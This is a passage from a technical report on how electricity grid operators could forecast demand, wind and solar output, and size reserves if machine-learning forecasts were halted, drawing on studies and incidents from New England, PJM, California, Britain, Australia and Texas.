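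Part of machine learning's advantage comes from its inputs. Nikseresht tested tree ensembles with and without recent demand as an input. In New England, the ensemble without it had an average error of 3.33 per cent, compared with 2.89 per cent for a regression on the calendar and recent temperatures. Adding recent demand cut the ensemble's error to 1.94 per cent. Conventional methods can use recent demand too, so an operator that wants a good fallback should start with one that does.

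### How much accuracy an operator would lose

Forecasters usually report the mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE:

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100\%}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left|\frac{L_t-\hat{L}_t}{L_t}\right|$$

$L_t$ is actual demand, and $n$ is the number of hours tested. A forecast of 49,000 megawatts when demand is 50,000 has an error of 2 per cent. MAPE is the average size of these errors, whether the forecasts were too high or too low. Hertel and colleagues use a similar measure, the average error in megawatts divided by average demand.

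The table compares simpler methods with trained models in three sets of tests and converts the difference into megawatts for a system with 50 gigawatts of demand. The California figures come from *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty* (Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang, 2026), in which the models received past weather data but no weather forecast for the next day.

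| Test | Simpler method | Trained model | Extra error at 50 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| New England, 2008–2016, 15–38 hours ahead (Nikseresht) | Regression with recent temperatures: 2.89% | Neural network: 1.85% | 520 MW |
| PJM, 2019–2021, 15–38 hours ahead (Nikseresht) | Regression with recent temperatures: 3.64% | Tree ensemble with recent demand: 2.38% | 630 MW |
| California, final year of 2021–2025 data, day ahead (Kaljevic and colleagues) | Linear model: 3.76% | Chronos-2, adjusted to local data: 2.55% | 605 MW |
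| South-west Germany, 2024–2025, up to 96 hours ahead (Hertel and colleagues) | Last day of the same type: 5.49% | Neural network: 2.22% | 1,635 MW |

Based on the PJM figures, the average forecast error on a 50-gigawatt system would grow from 1,190 megawatts with a trained model to 1,820 with the regression. If errors followed a bell curve, the error would exceed about 2.5 times the average in one hour out of 20, or roughly 2,900 megawatts with the trained model and 4,500 with the regression. Operators would need more reserve to cover the difference.

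The California linear model is simple in form but has thousands of fitted weights, so it would not count as a conventional method. The German comparison is the most pessimistic because copying the last similar day ignores the weather. Hertel and colleagues also tested a linear model on the German data, with an error of 3.67 per cent, but it too has far too many weights to count as conventional.

Nikseresht, and separately Hertel and colleagues, gave their models the weather that actually occurred. Real demand forecasts would be less accurate with either kind of method, because tomorrow's temperature must itself be forecast. At the 400 megawatts per degree in the regression example, a temperature forecast 3°C too warm on a winter evening would make the demand forecast 1,200 megawatts too low. Very poor weather forecasts can be worse than none. For an anonymous North American utility, Kaljevic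 and colleagues measured an error of 2.69 per cent from Chronos-2 without weather forecasts, 1.99 per cent with perfect ones and 5.62 per cent with very noisy ones. If a halt also made weather forecasts less accurate, an operator would have to check whether they still helped.

A better conventional method closes part of the gap. Nikseresht's own model combines a regression, a nine-parameter statistical formula that corrects for recent errors, and a tree ensemble. Without the trees, its error in PJM's area rose from 2.13 to 2.65 per cent. At a demand of 50 gigawatts, that error is only 135 megawatts larger than that of the best of the other trained models. The trees mattered more in New England, where removing them raised the error over four test years from 1.53 to 2.57 per cent.

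Additive models are another good candidate. They add up separate curves for temperature, time of day and other influences, and an engineer can plot each curve. In *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* (2025), an additive model forecast utilities' demand with an error of 4.21 per cent, compared with 5.53 for a tree ensemble, 5.76 for a method that searches for similar past cases and 9.46 for simply repeating a past pattern. The paper was written to present the additive model, so that model may have been tuned more carefully than the others. In *GraphToolbox* (2026), an additive model of national demand was more accurate than Chronos-2 but less accurate than the best neural network. Its root mean square error, a measure that gives large misses more weight, was 1,228 megawatts, compared with 1,647 for Chronos-2 and 881 for the neural network.

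A hurried regression can forecast demand less accurately than copying last week's values. *EnergyBench* (Genov, Martinez Alonso and Bergmeir, 2026) reports on a live test, running in Europe since October 2026, in which every model must forecast the next day before the electricity market closes. Each model's demand score is its error divided by the error from copying the same quarter-hour of the previous week, so a score below 1 is better than copying. The grid operators' own forecasts scored 0.61 and the best single foundation model scored 0.59, although the operators were slightly ahead when both were scored on the same days. Two linear regressions on weather scored 1.37 and 1.51. They were deliberately simple and untuned, and the test covers only about a month of autumn, but an operator that wrote a regression on the night of a halt might do no better. A linear formula that used only past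 demand scored 0.83, and copying the previous day scored 1.91, largely because the previous day is a poor guide at weekends.

So an operator that had kept a good regression running might lose about one percentage point of accuracy, and one with nothing ready might lose three or more. Hydro-Québec's experience fits this. Sylvain Clermont, who led a United Nations case study of the utility, told Thomas that its old and new models are both "pretty accurate" on a typical day, but the days when the old ones fail are becoming worse and more frequent.

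### Where simple methods do worst

Rooftop solar panels hide demand from the grid operator. A household that uses 3 kilowatts while its panels produce 2 appears on the grid as a demand of 1. Genov and colleagues give an example from the Netherlands. At midday on a sunny day, the national operator measured about 6 gigawatts of demand, while actual consumption was about 17. The other 11 gigawatts came mostly from small solar installations. If clouds cut this output to 3 gigawatts the next day and consumption stayed the same, the grid would have to supply 14, and an operator that had used the sunny day's demand as its forecast would be 8 gigawatts short.

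Engineers can account for rooftop solar by forecasting consumption and solar output separately. They estimate past rooftop output from installed capacity and sunshine, add it to measured demand, and fit the regression to the total. They then use a weather model to forecast rooftop output and subtract it from the regression's forecast. This works without machine learning, but it depends on an up-to-date register of panels. If the register omits a tenth of the panels, the midday forecast will be too high on every sunny day.

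Extreme weather falls outside the data that any method was fitted to. According to *Optimized SVR Framework for Electric Load Forecasting* (2025), peak demand in Texas in the winter of 2021 exceeded ERCOT's most extreme planning scenario by 15 gigawatts, or 22 per cent. That scenario was a seasonal estimate, not a day-ahead forecast, but a regression fitted to mild winters could also underestimate demand if inefficient electric heaters came on only in severe cold. Trained models are not always safer, because a standard tree ensemble cannot continue a trend beyond the range of its past data. Nikseresht therefore leaves temperature response and growth to the regression. Foundation models also have trouble with rare days. In Germany, Chronos-2 made large errors around public holidays, long weekends and the days before Christmas, and an engineer with a calendar could have corrected many of them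 by hand.

Electric cars add demand, often in the evening or overnight, that is missing from coefficients fitted to older data. A cheap night tariff can make thousands of cars start charging at the same moment, causing a step in demand that a temperature curve would not predict. Frequent refitting helps the forecast keep up with the growth in demand, but an operator has to enter a tariff change by hand.

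The electricity that large computing loads use depends on the work their users send them. Stewart and colleagues point out that neither the weather nor the time of day explains this demand, so a regression on both would predict it poorly. ERCOT forecasts its large flexible loads with a separate trained tool. Without one, an operator could take these loads out of the main regression, use a persistence forecast for each, and require the owners of the biggest to report planned changes by telephone. The rest of demand would remain fairly predictable.

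### Going back to a conventional forecast

An operator could start copying last week's demand within minutes, and probably should while engineers prepare something better. To restore a regression they need:

- at least a year of hourly demand, and preferably several, with temperatures from the same weather stations;
- a calendar of public and school holidays, past and future;
- monthly estimates of rooftop solar capacity, and a record of when large customers connected or left;
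- the last set of coefficients, with the date, units, program code and a sample of old forecasts to check that the program still gives the same answers.

The last item is easy to lose. Hydro-Québec still runs its older models beside the neural networks that it put into daily use in October 2023, but Clermont expects it to drop them once it is confident in the new ones. The older models contain tens of functions and hundreds of parameters that staff adjust regularly, so a printed formula would not be enough to revive them. Operators would also need working software. Hydro-Québec has published an open-source package for solving complex non-linear problems, according to LF Energy, a Linux Foundation project. Public code like this is easier to keep usable than a program stored only on a retired engineer's computer. Other operators should check what their current model replaced, because if it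 was an earlier neural network, the last permitted method may be so old that nobody on the staff has used it.

Forecasting takes little computing time. Nikseresht's program fitted its model, including the trees, and produced a year of forecasts in less than four minutes on an ordinary eight-core machine. Engineers would spend most of their time repairing data feeds, finding missing readings and checking the results against past days, which might take a day or two with a maintained archive or weeks without one. They should then refit the model regularly. Hertel and colleagues found that a neural network was more accurate when refitted every month than when refitted once a year, and a regression's coefficients go out of date for the same reasons.

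The fallback also needs a check for bias, meaning errors that keep falling on the same side. MAPE cannot reveal bias because it discards the sign, so operators should also average forecast minus actual demand for each hour of the day. The pattern suggests the cause:

| Pattern in the errors | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Too high at midday, mainly on sunny days | More rooftop solar than the register lists |
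| Too low in the evening or overnight | More electric cars, or a new tariff |
| Off by a similar amount at all hours | A large customer has started or stopped |
| Growing as the weather gets hotter or colder | Outdated temperature coefficients |

Automatic alarms can take weeks to detect a change in demand. Nikseresht's detector, run on PJM's data for 2020, raised an alarm on 5 April for a 3.9-gigawatt fall in demand that it dated to 9 March, when the pandemic was starting to close businesses. More sensitive detectors can give false alarms, because forecast errors naturally persist for days and can look like a lasting change. In simulations with strongly persistent errors, a detector that did not account for this persistence gave a false alarm after 75 days on average.

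An AI halt would cause a similar fall in demand because data centres would stop, but operators would know the date in advance or within minutes. They should subtract the lost demand by hand on the first day instead of waiting weeks for an alarm. They should also mark the date in the archive so that the next refit accounts for the change.

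## Forecasting wind and solar output without machine learning

To decide which power plants to run, an operator subtracts expected wind and solar output from expected demand. Other plants and storage must supply the remainder, called the net load. A wind forecast that is 1,000 megawatts too high leaves the same gap as a demand forecast that is 1,000 megawatts too low. In Texas, wind farms have produced up to 28,550 megawatts and solar plants up to 27,071, according to Khan (2025), in *Probabilistic Near Term Uncertainty Risk Assessments*. If the forecast for the solar record had been a tenth too high, ERCOT would have had to find about 2,700 megawatts elsewhere.

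### From weather to megawatts

A forecast for tomorrow starts with numerical weather prediction. A computer divides the atmosphere into boxes and solves the physical equations for how air, heat and moisture move between them. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a physical model called the IFS, with a standard grid spacing of 9 kilometres.

A wind farm on a ridge may be much windier than the average for its grid box in the weather model, so forecasters correct the forecast for each site. They can do this with a regression on past errors. If the wind at one farm has usually been 1.2 metres per second plus 1.1 times the forecast, they correct a forecast of 8 metres per second to 10.

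The next step converts weather into power. For a wind turbine, the physics gives

$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,A\,C_p\,v^3$$

where $\rho$ is the density of the air, $A$ is the area the blades sweep, $C_p$ is the share of the wind's energy that the turbine captures, and $v$ is wind speed. Because the speed is cubed, a forecast that is 10 per cent too high makes the power forecast 33 per cent too high. The formula holds only at moderate speeds. Above a certain speed the turbine stays at full output, and in a storm it shuts down to protect its blades. Engineers therefore use a power curve, which plots output against wind speed over the whole range. Errors are worst near the shutdown speed, where slightly more wind takes a turbine from full output to nothing.

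For solar panels, a simple version is

$$P = P_{max}\times\frac{G}{1000}\times\bigl[1-0.004\,(T-25)\bigr]$$

where $P_{max}$ is rated capacity, $G$ is the sunlight on the panels in watts per square metre, and $T$ is their temperature in degrees Celsius. A 100-megawatt plant with 600 watts of sunlight per square metre and panels at 45°C would produce about 55 megawatts.

Finally, the forecaster adds up the forecasts for each plant. Some errors cancel, as when a cloud misses one solar farm and covers another. Errors in the timing of a large weather system don't cancel, since a front that arrives an hour early affects every wind farm in its path.

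Machine learning can enter at any of these steps, and also when an operator blends forecasts from several suppliers:

| Step | Conventional method | What machine learning can do |
|---|---|---|
| Weather forecast | Physical equations | Replace the physical model, or predict cloud movement from satellite images |
| Correction to the site | Regression on past errors | Find errors that depend on many conditions at once |
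| Conversion to power | Power curve or panel formula | Learn the link between weather and output directly |
| Blending | Fixed weights based on past accuracy | Change the weights with the weather |

*Australian Wind Energy Forecasting System (AWEFS) and Australian Solar Energy Forecasting System* (2023), from the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), describes a largely conventional forecasting system. For forecasts up to eight days ahead, the system uses weather predictions from several commercial suppliers, the number of turbines or solar inverters that each owner reports as available, and any limits on the plant's output. For five-minute forecasts, it uses live measurements and sometimes a power curve, which AEMO updates daily for wind farms and every three months for solar farms. These fitted curves are simple enough to count as conventional. Even if an order banned all fitting, AEMO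 could keep using the last curve, but it would still have to ask its weather suppliers whether their predictions came from trained models.

### The next hour

Without machine learning, grid operators can use a persistence forecast for the next few minutes. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of California's grid, has used its own persistence forecast in five-minute dispatch since April 2018, according to CAISO's *Advances in the Use of Wind and Solar Forecasting* (2023). CAISO (2021) reported a 40 per cent improvement in accuracy over the forecasts from its two suppliers.

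Forecasters measure such comparisons with a skill score:

$$S = 1-\frac{E_{forecast}}{E_{persistence}}$$

$E$ is the average error of each method. A perfect forecast scores 1, one as accurate as persistence scores 0, and a less accurate one scores below 0. If CAISO's 40 per cent means that persistence had an error 40 per cent smaller than the suppliers' forecasts, those forecasts scored 1 − 1/0.6, or about −0.67.

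AEMO had a similar experience with forecasting five minutes ahead, where a reading from the plant itself is hard to improve on. Its forecast originally included a contribution of about 7 per cent from a forecast based on weather predictions, meant to give early notice of changes. AEMO told plant owners at its *Intermittent Generator Forum* (2020) that it had reviewed this blending and found it ineffective.

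Persistence gets worse as the horizon lengthens, and a little statistics shows how quickly. Suppose wind output varies around a steady average with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the correlation between output now and output $h$ hours later is $r_h$. The typical (root mean square) error of persistence is then

$$E_{persistence} = \sigma\sqrt{2(1-r_h)}$$

The table compares this with a hypothetical weather-based forecast whose error is 0.4σ at every horizon. Real weather forecasts also get worse at longer horizons, but much more slowly over the first day.

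| Correlation with current output | Error of persistence | Skill of the weather-based forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (minutes ahead) | 0.14σ | −1.83 |
| 0.9 | 0.45σ | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.00σ | 0.60 |
| 0 (days ahead) | 1.41σ | 0.72 |

Once the correlation falls below 0.5, an operator should get a smaller error by forecasting the long-run average every time. A simple improvement is to move the forecast towards that average as the horizon grows, using $\bar{P} + r_h(P_t - \bar{P})$, where $P_t$ is current output, $\bar{P}$ is the average and $r_h$ is the correlation at horizon $h$. At a correlation of 0.5, this cuts the error from 1.00σ to 0.87σ. An engineer can calculate the correlations from a year of records.

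Solar output needs a different adjustment because the sun's position changes predictably. The operator calculates what the panels would produce at each moment under a clear sky, finds the fraction they are producing now, and assumes that the fraction will stay the same:

$$\hat{P}_{t+h} = \frac{P_t}{P^{clear}_t}\,P^{clear}_{t+h}$$

For example, if a region's panels produce 12,000 megawatts at 16:00, when a clear sky would give 15,000, the fraction is 0.8. If a clear sky would give 9,000 megawatts at 17:00, the forecast for that hour is 7,200. Plain persistence would forecast 12,000, which on an ordinary afternoon would be thousands of megawatts too high. The adjusted method fails at sunrise because there is no useful fraction to carry forward, so the operator needs a weather forecast to start the day.

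It also misses approaching clouds. Satellite images can help without a trained model. If two images taken 15 minutes apart show that a cloud bank has moved 10 kilometres east, it is travelling at 40 kilometres an hour and should reach a solar farm another 20 kilometres east in half an hour. This works less well when clouds form or disappear on the way.

### What Britain gained from learned solar forecasts

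Predicting how clouds will change is one of the things a neural network can do better. Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) worked with Open Climate Fix, a non-profit company, on a tool that combines satellite images with weather data. They tested four models in the first stage of the project. For forecasts of national solar output up to two hours ahead in 2021, NESO's existing method had an average error of 650 megawatts, and the best new model had an average error of 233 megawatts, 64 per cent less.

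The baseline in that comparison was NESO's older forecast, not persistence, and it was easy to beat at short range. pv magazine's *AI powered solar forecasting helps UK grid operator reduce balancing costs* (2025) reports that the older forecast updated only about every six hours, while the new tool updates every 15 minutes. Some of the improvement must therefore have come from fresher data. Persistence adjusted for the sun would also use fresh data, so NESO would probably lose less than the full 417-megawatt improvement by going back to it. NESO would need a current estimate of solar output to start from, though, and would have to base it on a sample because most British panels are too small for it to meter directly.

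A later version used a neural network called PVNet for the first six hours of the forecast, a blend of PVNet and another model for hours six to eight, and the other model alone after that. NESO's *PV Nowcasting* reports that this version was about 40 per cent more accurate than two existing forecasts over the first eight hours. The finished tool, Quartz Solar, is now used in the control room and forecasts up to 36 hours ahead, according to NESO's *How solar is providing secure, clean and affordable energy to Great Britain*. It also gives a high and a low estimate, which helps staff decide how much reserve to hold.

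Open Climate Fix, the developer, estimates the tool's benefit at £30 million a year in avoided imbalance costs in *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save £30m*. That averages about £600,000 a week, with more in summer. Even if the true figure were several times larger, Britain could afford to lose the tool for weeks. Rare, large forecast errors are a bigger concern. Open Climate Fix reports that the tool halved large errors, so operators who switched it off should expect more of them.

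### Hours to days ahead

For forecasts more than a few hours ahead, the fallback is a physical weather model with fixed power curves, which works only if somebody still runs the physical model. Weather services have adopted learned models quickly since early 2025, and these are much cheaper to run. ECMWF says its learned ensemble, a set of 51 slightly varied forecasts, runs more than ten times faster than the physical system and uses about a thousandth of the energy.

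So far, the weather services have added learned models without shutting down the physical ones. ECMWF's first operational learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), started on 25 February 2025. In May 2026 ECMWF upgraded it together with its physical model, the IFS. ECMWF's stated objective is "not to replace physically based modelling" but to combine the strengths of physical and learned models (*Newsletter No. 187*, 2026).

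In December 2025, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) put three new weather forecasting systems into operation: a machine-learned version of its main global model, a machine-learned ensemble, and a combination of that ensemble with NOAA's physical one. In early tests, the learned ensemble extended useful forecasts by 18 to 24 hours, and the combination was consistently more accurate than either ensemble alone, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025). NOAA therefore has a practical reason to keep running the physical ensemble.

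Those tests also give a rough idea of how a halt would affect forecasts. If a learned forecast for five days ahead is about as good as a physical one for four, forecasters would lose about a day of lead time by switching it off. This would hurt decisions about maintenance and fuel more than the day-ahead schedule, for which physical forecasts are already fairly accurate. The physical IFS also has a finer grid than ECMWF's learned ensemble, whose points are about 31 kilometres apart according to ECMWF, so it can represent hills and coasts near a wind farm in more detail.

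The learned models still depend on the physical ones for their starting conditions. Any weather forecast needs a description of the whole atmosphere at its start, but observations leave large gaps. Every six hours, ECMWF fills them by combining an earlier short-range forecast with around 60 million observations from satellites, aircraft, ships, buoys and ground stations. This process, data assimilation, relies on the physical model, and ECMWF's learned model, the AIFS, starts from the result. Learned models mostly depend on physical ones for training too, as *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) explains. They learn from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, and from the physical system's later analyses.

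NOAA's learned model has a similar origin. *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an emulator of the physical global model. NOAA built it by further training GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, on NOAA's own analyses. The extra training helped most when the forecast began from the physical model's starting conditions, according to a NOAA release quoted on the link blog skybrian-links.

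An error at ECMWF in 2025 shows how closely the AIFS depends on the physical model. After an update to the physical model changed its soil moisture, the AIFS began to forecast blobs of rain far from any real weather system. ECMWF (2026) explained in a presentation that the AIFS had learned a false relationship between soil moisture and rainfall, and called the fault "Rain Pox". Staff corrected the starting conditions, retrained the AIFS and released the new version on 27 August. The physical model doesn't need the AIFS in the same way, so ECMWF could switch off the AIFS and still produce physical forecasts.

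Three things could still make this fallback fail. A physical model may contain small trained components, and the weather service would need a version that runs without them. A government that enforced a halt by closing large computing sites could close a weather service's supercomputer by mistake. And a service that eventually trained a model to start directly from observations could retire its physical system, saving a great deal of money. Losing a global physical model would also affect the many European national services that use one to set conditions at the edges of their own finer regional physical models. Grid operators should ask their weather service about all three risks.

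An operator also has to be able to use the physical forecast. An operator that builds its own wind and solar forecasts could probably switch to it within hours. One that buys finished forecasts in megawatts would need wind speeds and sunlight for each plant, along with each plant's location, capacity and power curve. Assembling this data from scratch could take weeks, but storing it in advance costs little.

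The lost accuracy matters more on some grids than on others. *Getting brighter* (2026), a US national laboratory study of day-ahead solar forecasts, found that better forecasts reduced the reserve needed for forecast errors by 30 per cent. It also found that flexibility in starting gas plants was a substitute for better forecasts. A grid with many quick-starting gas plants should therefore cope more easily with a return to physical forecasts than one that has to commit its plants a day ahead.

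### When a forecast goes missing

AEMO has the clearest written rule for replacing a bad forecast. It can suppress its wind or solar forecast if the forecast is badly wrong and threatens the grid's security. Its software then uses the plant's latest measured output for dispatch and for the schedule up to 40 hours ahead, and zero for the assessment of the coming week. Staff can replace either value with their own.

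Assuming zero output is cautious for one faulty wind farm, but in an AI halt the assumption could apply to every farm at once. The week-ahead assessment would then show a severe shortage that did not exist, and operators might cancel maintenance or start plants unnecessarily. Using one measured value for a whole day would also work poorly for solar, since a noon reading would put the same output in the schedule for midnight. AEMO would need overrides from a physical weather model within a few hours.

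If the measured output is unusable as well, the software uses the previous instruction to the plant, according to slides from AEMO (2018). AEMO also has a simplified forecast, which combines live wind speed or sunlight with a fixed power curve. It normally uses this for new plants until it has enough data for a full model. *What inputs and processes determine a semi-scheduled unit's availability for dispatch?* (2023), from the market news site WattClarity, shows both fallbacks in a flowchart.

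On 11 March 2025, AEMO's wind and solar forecasting systems failed after 16:00 and did not return until 09:40 the next morning. *AWEFS and ASEFS dispatch availability forecast outage on 11 March, 2025* (Corbet, 2025) found from market data that persistence forecasts replaced them for plants with 3,668 megawatts of available output. Persistence remained in use through a sunset and a sunrise. Plants that submit their own forecasts, usually from outside suppliers, were unaffected, but a halt that also stopped those suppliers would affect them. AEMO's systems failed again for four hours on the evening of 10 November 2026, according to WattClarity's *Solar and wind forecasting systems experience 4 hour outage on November 10*.

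Persistence forecasts can be wrong when an operator is holding a plant's output down. Suppose a wind farm could produce 100 megawatts, but AEMO has capped it at 40 because its power is too expensive at the current price. AEMO's normal forecast uses the wind speed and the power curve, so it stays at 100. A persistence forecast would drop to 40. Under AEMO's rules, a cap usually applies only when the instruction is lower than the forecast, so an instruction to produce 40 might no longer cap the farm's output. The farm could then rise to 100 and put 60 megawatts on the grid that the dispatch plan did not include. The simplified forecast avoids this because it starts from the wind speed.

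On 19 August 2025, a software update at one forecast supplier set the forecasts for 34 Australian plants to zero. The dispatch software scheduled other plants to replace them, but nothing capped the 34 plants, which kept producing. This created a surplus of about 1,550 megawatts, according to McArdle (2025) in *AEMO declares Scheduling Error*. Frequency rose above its normal upper limit of 50.15 hertz and peaked at 50.21. WattClarity (2025), citing AEMO's account, reports that the supplier ended the problem by suppressing its forecasts, so that AEMO's own forecasts replaced them. In an AI halt, a supplier that switches off its model must therefore make sure its system sends no forecasts rather than zeros, which the grid operator's software may accept as real.

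ERCOT relies more on its staff's judgement. Its manual for the control-room desk that watches wind and solar plants gives operators two wind forecasts and a rule for switching between them (ERCOT, 2025). Operators may switch if the other forecast has been more accurate and the current one has been too high by more than 2,000 megawatts for at least three hours, or by more than 3,000 megawatts for at least one. They may also act on a reliability concern, but the manual warns them against "chasing the forecast" for small gains. If both forecasts came from trained models, this rule would not help if machine learning were halted.

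An engineer would then have to enter the forecast by hand. According to Mago's *Wind and Solar Forecasting Practices at ERCOT*, ERCOT has been able to do this for wind since 2015, and ERCOT (2023) instructs staff to do it when severe weather has damaged a wind farm and its owner has not updated the data. For solar, ERCOT (2022) told staff to call an engineer if the forecast looked invalid, but only Maxar, an outside company, could overwrite it. An operator that relies on an outside company in this way should get its own means of overriding the forecast before a halt to machine learning.

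In California, the five-minute forecast would be the easiest to keep, since CAISO already uses persistence for it. For longer horizons, CAISO's staff can choose between two suppliers' forecasts or blend them, but they would need a physical forecast if both suppliers stopped.

### A fast fall in wind

Persistence is least accurate during a ramp, a large change in output over an hour or so. Suppose a region's wind farms are producing 15,000 megawatts at 17:00 when a weather front passes and the wind drops. Output falls by 60 megawatts a minute for an hour and then stays level. The table compares forecasts made five minutes and one hour ahead.

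| Time | Actual output (MW) | Error of five-minute persistence (MW) | Error of one-hour persistence (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17:00 | 15,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 17:30 | 13,200 | 300 | 1,800 |
| 18:00 | 11,400 | 300 | 3,600 |
| 18:30 | 11,400 | 0 | 1,800 |
| 19:00 | 11,400 | 0 | 0 |

While output is falling, five-minute dispatch is always 300 megawatts behind, which reserve can usually cover. The hour-ahead error is dangerous because operators use that forecast to decide whether to start more plants. The error is 3,600 megawatts at 18:00, possibly just as people get home and demand rises.

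A physical weather model would probably predict the front but get the time slightly wrong. If its predicted arrival time were half an hour late, its largest error would be 1,800 megawatts. The model's average error between 17:00 and 19:00 would be 900 megawatts, compared with 1,800 for one-hour persistence, which gives the model a skill score of 0.5.

Ordinary forecasts also miss ramps. Mago groups ERCOT's hour-ahead wind forecast errors for hours when wind output fell by more than 2,000 megawatts and for other high-risk hours. The average errors range from 517 to 1,824 megawatts. If one of those falls happened within a single hour, a persistence forecast would have missed by more than 2,000 megawatts.

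In this example, ERCOT's numerical thresholds for switching forecasts would not be met before the ramp was over, because the one-hour error exceeds 3,000 megawatts for only about 20 minutes and 2,000 megawatts for less than an hour. An operator using persistence forecasts needs an earlier warning.

The first sign would be a run of five-minute forecast errors in the same direction. Random errors change sign often, but here every forecast after 17:00 is 300 megawatts too high. Frequency would tend to run low, and automatic generation control would keep raising the output of other plants until they had little spare capacity left. On a map, output would already have dropped at the wind farms the front reached first, while those further along its path were still at full output.

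Assuming that output will keep falling at the same rate removes most of the error five minutes ahead, but at 18:00 it would give a forecast of 7,800 megawatts for 19:00, which is 3,600 too low. It is safer to correct the timing of the physical forecast. By 17:15 the operator can see that the front expected at 17:30 has already arrived, and can move the whole forecast half an hour earlier. The corrected forecast is 11,400 megawatts at 18:00, which leaves 45 minutes to start gas turbines.

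## Setting reserves when forecasts get worse

When a forecast is wrong, reserve covers the gap until other plants can start. Less accurate forecasts require more reserve, so an operator preparing for an AI halt needs to know how much more, what it would cost, and on which days nobody could supply it.

### Kinds of reserve

Operators hold several kinds of reserve because shortages develop at different speeds. The last column shows the average amount that ERCOT required in May 2026, according to the *ERCOT Wholesale Electricity Market Monthly Report* (2026) by Potomac Economics, the independent monitor of the Texas market.

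| Reserve | Speed | Main purpose | Required in Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation up | Seconds to 5 minutes | Small mismatches between dispatch runs | 542 MW |
| Responsive reserve | Seconds | Sudden loss of a large plant | 2,652 MW |
| Contingency reserve | 10 minutes | Restoring frequency, and forecast errors | 2,149 MW |
| Non-spinning reserve | 30 minutes | Longer forecast errors and breakdowns | 4,117 MW |

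If AI were halted, grid operators would have to hold more reserve to cover errors in net load forecasts. In Texas, most of that reserve is in the two slower kinds. The reserve that covers the largest single failure, such as the loss of a big nuclear unit, would not change.

### Calculating the margin

A common formula for the margin is

$$R = z\sqrt{\sigma_{demand}^2+\sigma_{wind}^2+\sigma_{solar}^2}$$

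Each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one forecast's errors, roughly their typical size. A more cautious operator chooses a larger factor $z$. If errors follow a bell curve, a $z$ of 2.33 gives enough reserve in 99 hours out of 100.

Suppose the typical errors with trained models are 600 megawatts for demand, 800 for wind and 500 for solar. The square root of the sum of their squares is 1,118 megawatts, and the margin is about 2,600. If the errors with fallback forecasts are 900, 1,300 and 800 megawatts, the margin rises to about 4,130. The operator would need roughly 1,500 megawatts more reserve, an increase of nearly 60 per cent.

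The formula assumes that the three errors are independent, so that they often partly cancel. In a storm they tend to add up. A cold front that arrives early can increase heating demand, cover solar panels with cloud and ice up wind turbines, all in the same hour. If every pair of errors has a correlation of $\rho$, counting an error as positive when it leaves the grid short, the sum under the square root gains an extra term:

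$$2\rho\,(\sigma_{demand}\sigma_{wind}+\sigma_{demand}\sigma_{solar}+\sigma_{wind}\sigma_{solar})$$

With the same illustrative errors, this term makes a large difference:

| Correlation | Margin with trained models | Margin with fallback forecasts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,605 MW | 4,129 MW | 1,524 MW |
| 0.5 | 3,632 MW | 5,740 MW | 2,108 MW |
| 1 | 4,427 MW | 6,990 MW | 2,563 MW |

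The bell curve also fails in storms, because very large errors are more common than it predicts. During Winter Storm Heather in January 2024, the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid in much of the central United States, raised one reserve from a level meant to cover 99 per cent of errors to one meant to cover 99.7 per cent. On a bell curve, that step would add less than a fifth, but MISO increased the amount it added to a base reserve from 900 to 1,600 megawatts (MISO 2024). Although the total rose by a smaller percentage, the increase still suggests that the worst errors are very large.

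Operators can avoid both assumptions by using past errors directly. They take the combined net load error for each hour, sort the errors by size, and hold enough reserve to cover all but the largest few. With 1,000 past errors and a 99 per cent target, they would ignore the ten largest. ERCOT (2025) uses this method for regulation, taking the 95th percentile of net load errors from the same month of the previous two years.

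### The price of a larger margin in Texas

ERCOT sets requirements for its two slower reserves with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with random inputs. None of the steps described in *Preview of ERCOT Recommendation regarding 2027 ERCOT Methodologies* (Mago, 2026) needs a trained model. The program draws forecast errors and plant breakdowns, subtracts some of the spare capacity that would probably be available anyway, and checks whether enough reserve would remain to restore the two fast kinds. It increases the requirement until the chance of falling short is acceptably low.

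In July 2026, ERCOT found mistakes in this program that had understated the uncertainty in net load. Correcting them would have raised the requirement by about 3,700 megawatts in an average hour, according to ERCOT's *Discrepancy from 2026 Ancillary Services Methodology* (2026). The requirement in use had averaged about 5,200 megawatts from January to May, so the correction would have increased it by about 70 per cent. That is slightly more than the increase in the illustrative sum, so 3,700 megawatts is a reasonable, fairly pessimistic estimate of the extra reserve Texas would need in a halt.

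The table shows what that amount would cost for one week at Potomac Economics' monthly average prices for non-spinning reserve. The last column compares this with the cost of the week's electricity at average real-time prices.

| Prices from | Price per megawatt per hour | Cost of 3,700 MW for a week | Share of energy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | $8.80 | $5.5 million | 1.1% |
| February 2026 | $1.59 | $1.0 million | 0.6% |
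| May 2026 | $4.58 | $2.8 million | 1.1% |

These cost estimates are too low if the extra purchase raises the price, because the operator then pays more for all of its non-spinning reserve. If the price in May 2026 had risen to $9.98, the average for May 2025, the extra cost would have been about $9.9 million a week.

Holding more reserve can also raise energy prices, because capacity held in reserve can't sell its energy and more expensive plants have to run instead. In summer 2023, ERCOT introduced contingency reserve and nearly doubled the reserve it kept online. RTO Insider's *ERCOT IMM Raises Concerns over Newest Ancillary Service* reports that the market monitor put the cost at $608 million, which is about $50 million a week. Texas has added many batteries since then, so that figure is no longer current, but a grid with little spare capacity could still face costs on that scale.

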